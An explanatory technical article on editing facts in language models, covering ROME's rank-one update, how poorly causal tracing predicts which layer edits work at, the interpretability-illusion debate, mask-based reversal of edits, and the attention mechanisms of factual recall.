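If a model stores a fact in the weights of a few middle MLP layers, changing those weights should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues built ROME to test this idea and found that edits worked best, on average, near the layer where tracing effects peaked. Hase and colleagues then compared traces and edits one fact at a time. They found that how strongly a layer restored a fact barely predicted how well editing that layer would work.

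### How ROME rewrites a fact

An MLP layer produces its output by multiplying a vector k, which holds the activations of all the layer's neurons, by a matrix W. ROME treats W as a memory, with k as the key and the output Wk as the value. Each key is the whole pattern of neuron activations, whereas Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key. Under ROME's interpretation, the pattern at the last token of "Space Needle" retrieves what the layer has stored about the building.

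Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME does this in three steps:

1. It finds the key. The model reads several texts that have random openings and end in "Space Needle". ROME records the neuron activations at the last subject token, in the layer to be edited, and averages them to get k.
2. It finds the value. ROME searches by gradient descent for a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the building remains a tower.
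3. It writes the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W′ is the edited matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the difference between the new value and the one the layer retrieves before the edit, divided by a single number. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. Meng and colleagues estimated C from the activations at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

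Multiplying the edited matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, so the new key retrieves exactly the new value. For any other key q, the output shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. If (C⁻¹k)ᵀq is a tenth of (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, the output for q's subject changes by a tenth as much as the output for k. If W was already the best least-squares fit to the old keys and values, the edited matrix has the smallest total squared error on them of any matrix that stores the new pair exactly.

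The algebra works for any matrix, whether or not it stores facts. ROME also picks v so that the rest of the network will produce "Paris", so the edit is almost guaranteed to succeed on the original prompt wherever such a v exists. Testing whether the edit carries over to other wordings and leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged is more informative.

ROME did well on both reworded prompts and similar subjects when Meng and colleagues used it to edit layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, using 7,500 CounterFact records. The new answer became more probable than the true one for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects, the true answer remained more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single MLP matrix scored 87.9% on reworded prompts but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

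### Edits at every layer and token

Meng and colleagues ran ROME at each combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation and specificity were both highest in the middle layers. Generalisation peaked at layer 18, and the traces of MLP outputs had peaked at layer 17. They took this agreement as confirmation that the MLP layers identified by tracing store the facts.

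The result for tokens follows partly from ROME's design. A key taken at "Space" would also match "Space Shuttle". A key taken after the name would depend on the wording of the question, and might match the same question about another building. The last subject token identifies the building and stays the same in CounterFact's rewordings, which don't change the subject's name. We would expect it to be the best token for ROME regardless of where the model stored the fact, as long as the model has combined the tokens of the name by then.

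The best layer to edit seems to depend on the editing method. Meng and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning as a comparison and tried it at each layer on 50 facts. They chose layer 1 for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 for GPT-J. When they limited how much each weight could change, they chose layer 0 for both models. If a fact's location determined the best layer to edit, the methods should have agreed more closely.

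A further experiment changed the attention weights at layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, in the late site. The edited model repeated that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but when asked what the tower is, it described a symbol of France. This fits the idea that late attention reads out a fact the model has already recalled. But the edit used constrained fine-tuning instead of ROME, so either the location or the method could explain the failure.

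### One fact at a time

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They used ROME to replace each correct answer with a false one, editing one layer at a time. They tested nine of the model's 28 layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is ROME's default for this model.

They measured the success of an edit with a rewrite score:

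rewrite score = (P(false answer after the edit) − P(false answer before)) / (1 − P(false answer before))

A score of 1 means the edit raised the false answer's probability to 1. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.51, half of the possible increase, the score is 0.5. For tracing, they used the fractional effect, the indirect effect divided by the total effect. They restored five MLP outputs at a time and took each layer's largest effect across tokens.

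At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13. It should have been positive if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and asked how much of the variance in rewrite scores a regression could explain:

| What the regression uses | Variance in rewrite score explained |
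|---|---|
| Tracing effect alone | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer alone | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variation in ROME's score mainly because edits at layer 28, the last one tested, fail. A rough calculation from the reported regression errors puts the average score there near zero. At each of the other eight layers tested, the average was above 96%, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

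Other measurements left more variance for tracing to explain. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 75.8%. When they scored ROME on reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. This gain is larger, but most of the variation between facts remains unexplained.

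The result also survived several changes to the experiment:

- It held in GPT-2 XL, and on zsRE, a dataset of questions instead of unfinished sentences.
- Using ten-layer windows, or only the effect at the last subject token, made little difference.
- So did replacing tracing with a test that set clean MLP outputs to zero.
- In 74 of the 652 facts, the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, so these facts should have been the easiest to target. For them, tracing raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

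### Why the averages can agree when the facts do not

Meng and colleagues compared the average of many traces with the average of many edits. Suppose that tracing peaks at layer 6 for seven facts in ten and at layer 17 for the other three, while every edit scores 0.9 at layer 6 and 0.7 at layer 17. Both averages peak at layer 6, so tracing appears to pick the best layer to edit. But editing each fact at the layer where its own trace peaks would give worse results for three facts than always editing layer 6, and the same results for the other seven.

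For many facts in GPT-J, the causal tracing effect peaks outside the layers that researchers usually edit, yet edits at the usual layers work for those facts too.

There is also little to gain from choosing a layer for each fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited every fact at every layer with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The score here is the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts:

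| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| LLaMA2-7B, CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.9995 |
| Gemma3-12B, CounterFact | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.890 | 0.826 |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 0.930 | 0.854 |

On CounterFact, even a perfect method for picking each fact's layer could hardly improve on editing the same layer for every fact. There is more room for improvement on WikiBio, where the edits insert longer biographical statements, so a good way to choose the layer for each fact might be useful there.

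### Would tracing predict a different kind of edit?

The original edit gives a fact a false answer. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", for example, it replaces the true answer, Spain, with Sweden. This may be the wrong test, because tracing measures how the model recovers the true answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, each changing the target, the goal or the input. They tested each problem with four methods: ROME, fine-tuning one layer, fine-tuning five layers, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers.

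| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 percentage points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise damages the name | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
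| Fact forcing | Make the model answer "Spain" even when noise damages the name | 3.2 points |

Tracing's failure is most surprising for erasure, since knowing where a fact is stored should help someone delete it. Hase and colleagues tested erasure on the 489 facts whose true answer had a probability of at least 0.02, so that there was something to erase. The choice of layer again explained most of the variance in erasure success, and tracing results explained almost none of the rest with any of the four editing methods.

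Fact forcing has little practical use, but it is the editing task most similar to tracing, because the goal in both is to recover the true answer from a damaged name. Tracing helped most with fine-tuning five layers, where it raised the explained variance from 63.4% to 66.6%. With ROME, it added only 0.3 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues compared the problems and attributed the stronger relationship to the noisy input. Amplification also raises the probability of the true answer, but it uses a clean prompt, and tracing was less predictive there. This suggests that a trace contains some information about how the model behaves when the name is damaged, but that little of it carries over to normal prompts. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the trace to choose one.

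### What could explain the mismatch?

The traces of individual facts could be wrong, partly because the window of restored layers is cut short at the ends of the network. With ten-layer windows in GPT-J, the score plotted at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the score at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. This favours layer 5, and Hase and colleagues found that smaller windows moved many peaks towards the first and last layers. Errors in locating a fact would weaken any real relationship between tracing results and editing success. But they probably don't account for all of the mismatch, because zeroing the MLP outputs gave the same result without adding noise to the subject's name.

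Hase and colleagues prefer another explanation, that tracing is right but doesn't show which weights to edit. It identifies the states that carry information about the answer while the model runs. The weights one can change to alter the answer need not be the ones that produced that information. On this view, the success or failure of an edit isn't evidence for or against a trace, which weakens Meng and colleagues' main evidence that the middle layers store facts.

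They also suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer might then override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. If they are right, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the new fact, but not that it held the old one.

Hase and colleagues admit that such flexibility would be surprising, because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones. They cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues to say that arbitrary layer swaps do great damage, but Meng and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that exchanging layers changes the model's behaviour very little.

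The last two explanations are compatible, and together they fit the results best. ROME's success at eight of the nine layers is hard to explain if editing a fact works only at the layer that stores it. That success is also what we would expect if tracing and editing depended on different properties of the network.

Something similar happens with truthfulness, a behaviour much broader than recalling a single fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied it in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick out 16 heads and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. With that method, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random sets often did as well as the chosen ones,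 and both did nearly as well as training the whole model.

They also tested 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each worked just as well. The original advantage may have arisen because the same activation statistics determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them. ROME has a similar weakness, since Meng and colleagues designed it around what tracing had found. A fair comparison between layers would use the best possible edit at each one.

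### Where tracing does help

Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They add that this evidence also comes from averages, and that comparing tokens fact by fact would provide stronger evidence.

Park and Jo also found that edits work best at the subject's tokens in diffusion language models, which fill in blanks. In both of their main models, MEMIT edits did best at the last subject token, well at the first, and much worse after the name. A key taken after the name would be a poor choice in these models too, so ROME-style editing may work best at the subject for the reason given earlier. Still, tracing did identify a useful token in models very different from GPT-2 XL.

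Tracing was less reliable for choosing which layers to edit. Park and Jo compared the average tracing effect with the average success of edits across windows of layers, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect faded after the early-to-middle layers, while edits kept succeeding well past them.

These results extend the comparison beyond the original tests, which Hase and colleagues acknowledge were narrow. Those tests used two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, and short English prompts about simple relations. The researchers warn that larger models, other kinds of knowledge or other editing methods might behave differently.

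### Choosing a layer in practice

Researchers still use tracing to choose layers, usually one range for a whole model. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 CounterFact prompts in each of six models and edited the neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). Someone who picks layers this way would edit different parts of the two versions. The peak alone doesn't show whether the best layers to edit also move, so it's unclear whether this helps.

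For choosing one layer per model, tracing is better than guessing. Datta and colleagues compared it with random choice and with a method of their own, which looks for the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers are most closely aligned. They tested all three on zsRE, using an overall score that combines the success of the edit with its effects on rewordings, related questions and unrelated facts:

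| Model | Random layers | Layer chosen by tracing | Layer chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

The figures for random selection are averages over just three layers, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The gradient method also usually beat tracing on other datasets.

With some editing methods, the choice of layer has little effect on whether an edit succeeds. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used a trained network to edit Gemma3. Edits to the last three layers succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. The layers chosen by tracing had a clearer advantage over the last three on one measure of generalisation, scoring 75.0 against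 70.9.

The best layer also depends on the goal of the edit. For CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, Datta and colleagues found that layer 18 was best for inserting the new answer and for making it carry over to reworded prompts, but the final layer was best for leaving other facts unchanged. That is a poor reason to edit the final layer if edits there barely work, as in GPT-J. Hase and colleagues found a less trivial trade-off, in which later layers were generally better at preserving the subject's other properties. A trace gives only one ranking of the layers, so it can't identify the best layer for all of these goals.

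Researchers can avoid the problem by testing edits directly. Park and Jo did this for each of their models, testing every window of four layers on 500 facts and keeping the window that did best on the original and reworded prompts. This takes more computation than using a default layer, but not always more than tracing. When Datta and colleagues timed the methods on GPT-2 XL, tracing sometimes took about as long as testing an edit at every layer.

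## Why can an edit succeed in a layer that does not hold the fact?

Hase and colleagues found that ROME can change a fact at layers where tracing shows little effect. This may be because ROME only needs a layer where the neurons' activity identifies the subject and the output can influence the answer. A layer can meet both conditions without taking any part in recall. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out how this could happen by showing that a problem in activation patching also applies to editing.

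### Patching along one direction

Activation patching usually copies a whole state, such as the activations of all the neurons in an MLP layer. But a model may spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers also patch single directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity, written as a vector v of length one. The dot product v · h measures how much of that pattern a state h contains. Patching along v gives the target prompt's state the amount found in the source prompt's state and changes nothing else:

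h(patched) = h(target) + (v · h(source) − v · h(target)) v

The patch can change the answer only if the two prompts differ along v and later parts of the network respond to a change along v. If it does change the answer, one might conclude that the model carries the relevant information along v. Makelov and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, because v can combine two unrelated directions:

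- A disconnected direction varies with the input but can't affect the output.
- A dormant direction can affect the output but hardly varies with the input.

Patching along either one alone does nothing, or almost nothing. Patching along their sum can change the answer.

### A network that copies its input

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes one number, x, and computes three hidden values. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so the hidden values are (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x.

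The third hidden value carries the signal. The first is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

Suppose the target input is 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 3, with hidden values (3, 0, 3):

| What is patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
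| First value | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Sum of the first two directions | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| First two values, each copied in full | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |

For the sum, v is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source contains 3/√2 of this pattern and the target 1/√2, a difference of √2. Adding √2 times v raises each of the first two values by 1. Raising the first does not change the output, but the second has an output weight of 2, so the output goes from 1 to 3.

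The output is now what the source input would have produced, but the third value, which carries the signal, is still 1. The patch used a difference in the disconnected value to activate the dormant value, which no ordinary input activates.

The last row shows how to detect the problem. Suppose the first two values belong to an MLP layer and the third to the residual stream that bypasses it. Copying the whole layer has no effect, which is correct because the layer plays no part in the computation, but patching one direction inside it makes the layer look essential.

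### Why MLP layers have room for this

In GPT-2 models, an MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. The activity for "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" is likely to differ partly in those dimensions, which provides a disconnected direction. A dormant direction should also exist, because the layer's output matrix can produce almost any vector given the right neuron activity, including vectors that later layers would turn into "Rome".

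Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in any MLP layer that sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They tested this on the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 Small, using MLP layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They chose the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect, in this case making the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order.

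Patching along the trained direction reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. Patching along the same direction without its disconnected part reduced it by only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the difference in favor of the right name.

They then replaced the layer's weights with random ones, trained a new direction on the resulting activations, and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. The new direction worked even better than the original. Random weights can't have learned anything about names, so the patch's success must depend mainly on the layer's position in the network. This is the paper's most convincing experiment, although it doesn't involve recalled facts.

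### Changing a fact with one direction

Makelov and colleagues studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of CounterFact facts that the model recalled correctly. The facts in each pair shared a relation, for example the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They patched neuron activations at the subject's last token from one prompt into the other, and trained a direction to make the model give the other fact's answer.

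Patching along the trained direction often changed the answer, but removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated this effect. Patching all the neurons in the layer barely changed the logit difference between the two answers.

If a layer supplied the city by itself, copying all of its activity from the Colosseum prompt should move the answer towards Rome. But copying a single direction moved the answer far more than copying the whole layer. The single-direction patch must therefore have put the layer into a state that neither prompt produces.

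The layer may still play a part in recall even though the whole-layer patch failed, because a layer that contributed a small share would give the same result. In causal tracing, restoring a single MLP output also had almost no effect, even at the early site. The comparison shows only that a patch along one trained direction can succeed whether or not the layer normally contributes.

### How ROME edits resemble these patches

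ROME adds a rank-one matrix, abᵀ, to an MLP layer's output matrix W. For neuron activity x, this adds (b · x)a to the layer's output, where b · x measures how closely x matches the subject's key and a pushes the model towards the new answer.

A patch along v has a similar form, because it adds some multiple of Wv to the output. It is less flexible, though, since v determines both what the patch measures and what it writes, and its length is fixed at one. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a looser intervention. They let v have any length and removed the pattern instead of copying its amount from another prompt:

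x(new) = x − (v · x) v

This adds −(v · x)Wv to the layer's output. For each ROME edit, they looked for a v that made this addition as close as possible to (b · x)a. The match relies on the disconnected directions, because adding one of them to v changes v · x without changing Wv.

In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the two interventions were very similar on every measure. They raised the new answer's probability and changed the layer's overall outputs by similar amounts, and v pointed in nearly the same direction as b, apart from sign. Removing the disconnected part of v lowered every rewrite score to below 0.001.

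Conversely, for any patch along one direction of an MLP layer's neurons, some rank-one edit gives exactly the same layer output at the patched token. Unlike the patch, the edit also acts at every other token, but this made almost no difference to the model's predictions.

ROME can therefore work by making the layer respond to a pattern that the original matrix did not respond to, and write a vector that it did not previously write for that subject. Neither step requires the layer to have stored the old fact. We would then expect edits to succeed at many layers, as long as the subject is identifiable there and later layers can still carry the new vector to the answer. This matches results in GPT-J, where edits worked at eight of the nine layers tested. They failed only at the last layer, where no attention remains to move anything from the subject to the end of the prompt. That failure would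 be expected under any account of recall, so it doesn't favour this explanation over others.

The close match begins at layer 20, but tracing of MLP outputs peaks around layer 17, and Meng and colleagues made their main edits at layer 18. Edits around those layers may well work in the same way, but the measurements support this less strongly. Makelov and colleagues also didn't check whether their substitute for ROME carries over to related facts as a ROME edit does.

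An edit is supposed to change how the model works, so they don't regard its use of a dormant pathway as a fault. But the edit's success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call a patch of this kind an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a perfectly good explanation can count as an illusion under Makelov and colleagues' test.

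Wu and colleagues use the example of the third hidden value in the copying network, which both sides accept as a sound explanation. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights ignore, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the full direction gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with only the second part gives 1.8, which is 20% of the effect. By this test, the direction that carries the signal would count as an illusion.

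That 20% depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length of about 0.45. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the second part to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the test can't distinguish the sound direction from the supposed illusion in this network. If we take the sum of the first two directions and remove what the output weights ignore, the remainder points the same way as the second part, so it also keeps its full effect after rescaling.

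Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that neuron activity varies with the input, and there is no reason for all of that variation to lie in directions that the next matrix responds to. A faithful description of what the model represents may therefore include disconnected directions, which the next matrix ignores. They agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers, but see this as a fact about the geometry of the model's representations.

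Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in the copying network depend on the choice of axes, which supports this view. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along the sum of the first two directions, that axis carries the signal from input to output, while the other two are disconnected and dormant. The network computes the same function either way, so nothing in its arithmetic makes one description the true one.

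They reply that in a transformer, a rotation like this would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses the layer. They think these should remain separate, because MLP layers and attention heads seem to do different jobs. Otherwise, many MLP layers would contain two strong signals that almost exactly cancel, which they find implausible. Their judgement is reasonable, and the experiment with random weights supports it, but it depends on a prior view about which parts of a network are meaningful.

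### Training and evaluation

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. In the task with John and Mary, the trained direction in MLP layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, since they have seen success rates of around 85% with DAS in other work. They also point out that a large percentage fall in logit difference can be trivial. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

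In this task, however, the model starts out much more confident, with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that several attention heads normally carry this signal, so a single component could matter without changing the answer by itself.

The patches did change the model's answers about facts, so the main concern is overfitting. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this can produce a direction that just makes the model return "Rome", which reveals nothing about how the model represents the locations of buildings. They would train on many facts and test on others.

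The later conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), also titled *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, accepts part of this. Geiger is an author of both this version and the reply. The conference version adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. It also reports that the disconnected part of each trained direction closely matched the difference between the two subjects' activations, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The search had apparently picked up whatever distinguished those two names, as we would expect from overfitting.

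This is a serious objection to using such a direction to find how a model represents facts in general. It matters much less for editing, because ROME also optimises for one fact at a time. If a search on a single fact can make a layer produce almost any chosen answer, a successful ROME edit is poor evidence that the layer held the original answer, whether or not one calls the patches illusions.

### What a successful edit can prove

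Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness lead to a similar conclusion without relying on dormant directions. Edits to random attention heads often worked as well as edits to heads chosen with probes. Editing any one of five heads was enough, yet none of the five had a high probe score.

Their edits are also rank-one changes, each of which writes a vector at a strength set by measured activity. As they describe the method, only the vector is restricted to the chosen heads, and the strength can depend on activity in all 32 heads of the layer. An edit to a "single head" may therefore use information from the other heads. This makes its success less surprising, and it means the experiment doesn't show that one arbitrary head contains everything the edit needs.

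Wang and Veitch distinguish a weak and a strong sense of localisation. In the weak sense, a behaviour is localised wherever an edit can change it, so any successful edit proves the claim by definition. In the strong sense, the location must be unique, or at least necessary. They accept that useful senses may exist between these two, but see none that would fit a location where edits work no better than at a random one.

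The heads chosen by probes had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to give true answers higher probabilities than false ones. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might matter more for what the model knows than for what it writes, though they don't consider the evidence rigorous. Testing that suggestion would at least address a more specific question than testing whether an edit works.

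### One mask for many edits

If edits override facts instead of rewriting them, edits to unrelated facts might all depend on the same weights. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this with ROME and MEMIT in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They trained a single mask, which sets selected weights in the edited matrix to zero, to undo many edits at once. The training objective favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights, and kept the model's behaviour close to that of the unedited model.

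For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 others involving the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 new edits. An edit counted as reversed if the original answer became more probable than the new one:

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top prediction matches the unedited model |
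|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask also did limited damage to the models' general ability, as measured by perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary text). ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In most other cases the mask raised perplexity slightly. The largest increase was from 10.78 to 12.53, in LLaMA-3.2 after MEMIT edits.

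This is good evidence that the edits left the original facts recoverable. The mask wasn't trained on the test facts, so it could hardly have supplied their answers. But the result doesn't show where the information survived. It could be in other layers, or in the edited matrix itself, since ROME adds to the old weights without deleting them.

Similarities between the edits could also come from the editing method. ROME uses the same matrix C for every edit to a layer, and the keys of different subjects probably overlap. Its updates might therefore be large in similar positions even if the model stored the original facts in completely different ways. A shared mask is better evidence of how ROME and MEMIT write facts than of how training writes them.

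### Do edits override the old fact?

Holmov and colleagues propose that edits work through "overattention". On their account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, later attention layers respond too much to it, and this prevents the original fact from reaching the answer.

In GPT-2 XL, the layer edited by ROME added 4.55 to the new answer's logit, compared with a baseline of 0.13, and later attention layers also added much more than usual. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution was only modestly larger, but the contribution from attention rose sharply at layers 19 to 21. Later MLP layers behaved in broadly the same way for original and edited facts. Applying the mask removed the surge in the attention layers' contribution.

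These measurements support a strong override, but not necessarily a change in which positions the heads attend to. A head that gives the subject the same attention weight as before will still add more to the answer if the state there contains a stronger signal. The logit contributions alone can't distinguish this from a head that attends to the subject more.

ROME produces strong signals. In GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answers an average probability of 0.87, while the unedited model had given the original answers an average of only 0.045. A signal that strong would very likely override an ordinary recalled fact.

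In another test, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, and they conclude that edits need the masked weights. That conclusion is too strong, because more than a third of the edits still worked. ROME also calculates its update as if all of it will take effect, so blocking part of the update can stop the layer from producing the planned output, even if a method that accounted for the mask could produce it.

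The results fit best with each edit having its own key and new answer but using many of the same weights as other edits to override the old answer. A shared override can't be the whole edit, since the edit has to respond to the Space Needle in particular and produce "Paris" in particular. The mask's success is better evidence for an override than edits' frequent failure to carry over to reversed statements of a fact. An override would help explain that failure, but separate storage of the two directions would explain it equally well.

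An override could also work in a layer that does store the original fact, so the mask results are not evidence against Meng and colleagues' claim that the middle MLP layers store facts. Successful edits are not evidence for the claim either.

They matter more for anyone who wants to remove information from a model. Holmov and colleagues present the mask as a defence because it can undo malicious edits without a record of the changes. But if someone used ROME to suppress dangerous knowledge in a model with public weights, a similar mask might restore much of it.

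## What is the mechanism of recall, and does finding it give better edits?

ROME can change a model's answer by adding a strong new signal that overrides whatever the model recalls. Removing the old fact would require knowing how the model gets from "Space Needle" to "Seattle". Causal tracing identifies the middle layers at the last subject token and the upper layers at the end of the prompt, but it doesn't show what those layers compute or how information passes between them.

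### Blocking attention

Anything the model recalls at the name has to reach the end of the prompt through attention. To find the layers where this happens, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention from the last token to certain earlier tokens. They did so by setting the attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights zero. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly. Unlike tracing, this method starts from an undamaged prompt and removes connections.

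Blocking the last token's attention to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and did so in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

To see what the subject's state contains by then, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the output matrix, as if it were the model's final state, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words, much as Choe and colleagues later did. At the last subject token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The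 embeddings alone don't explain this, since even the best-scoring embedding in each name averaged 19.3%.

Most of the increase came from the early MLP layers. Setting ten of them to zero at the last subject token cut the count at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. In this lookup step, the model adds facts about a subject to that subject's internal representation.

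The extraction step comes later, when attention reads out the requested fact. In 68.2% of prompts, the model's final answer was the top-scoring token in at least one attention layer's output at the last token. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention was not simply copying the most prominent item. Extraction depended on the lookup step. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers a version of the subject's state from before most of the facts had been added, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

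This account largely matches what Meng and colleagues had proposed from tracing, which was that facts build up at the early site and attention reads them out at the late one. It also fits the result of their freezing test.

The layers don't match exactly, though. Geva and colleagues found that the early MLP layers matter most for the lookup step, while tracing of MLP outputs peaked around layer 17. One likely reason is that a clean MLP output at layer 17 was computed from a state that earlier layers had already enriched, so restoring it also restores some of what those layers added. A trace could therefore peak after much of the lookup has happened.

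Some of the association may also be stored in the attention weights. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights alone linked a token in the subject's name to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. If these links are real, editing only the MLP layers leaves part of the fact in place. The check is approximate because it applies each head to bare token embeddings instead of the enriched states the head normally receives.

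Reading intermediate states through the output matrix is approximate too, especially in early layers. Blocking attention in one range of layers can miss some routes because it doesn't stop information that has already moved to another token.

### Many contributions to one answer

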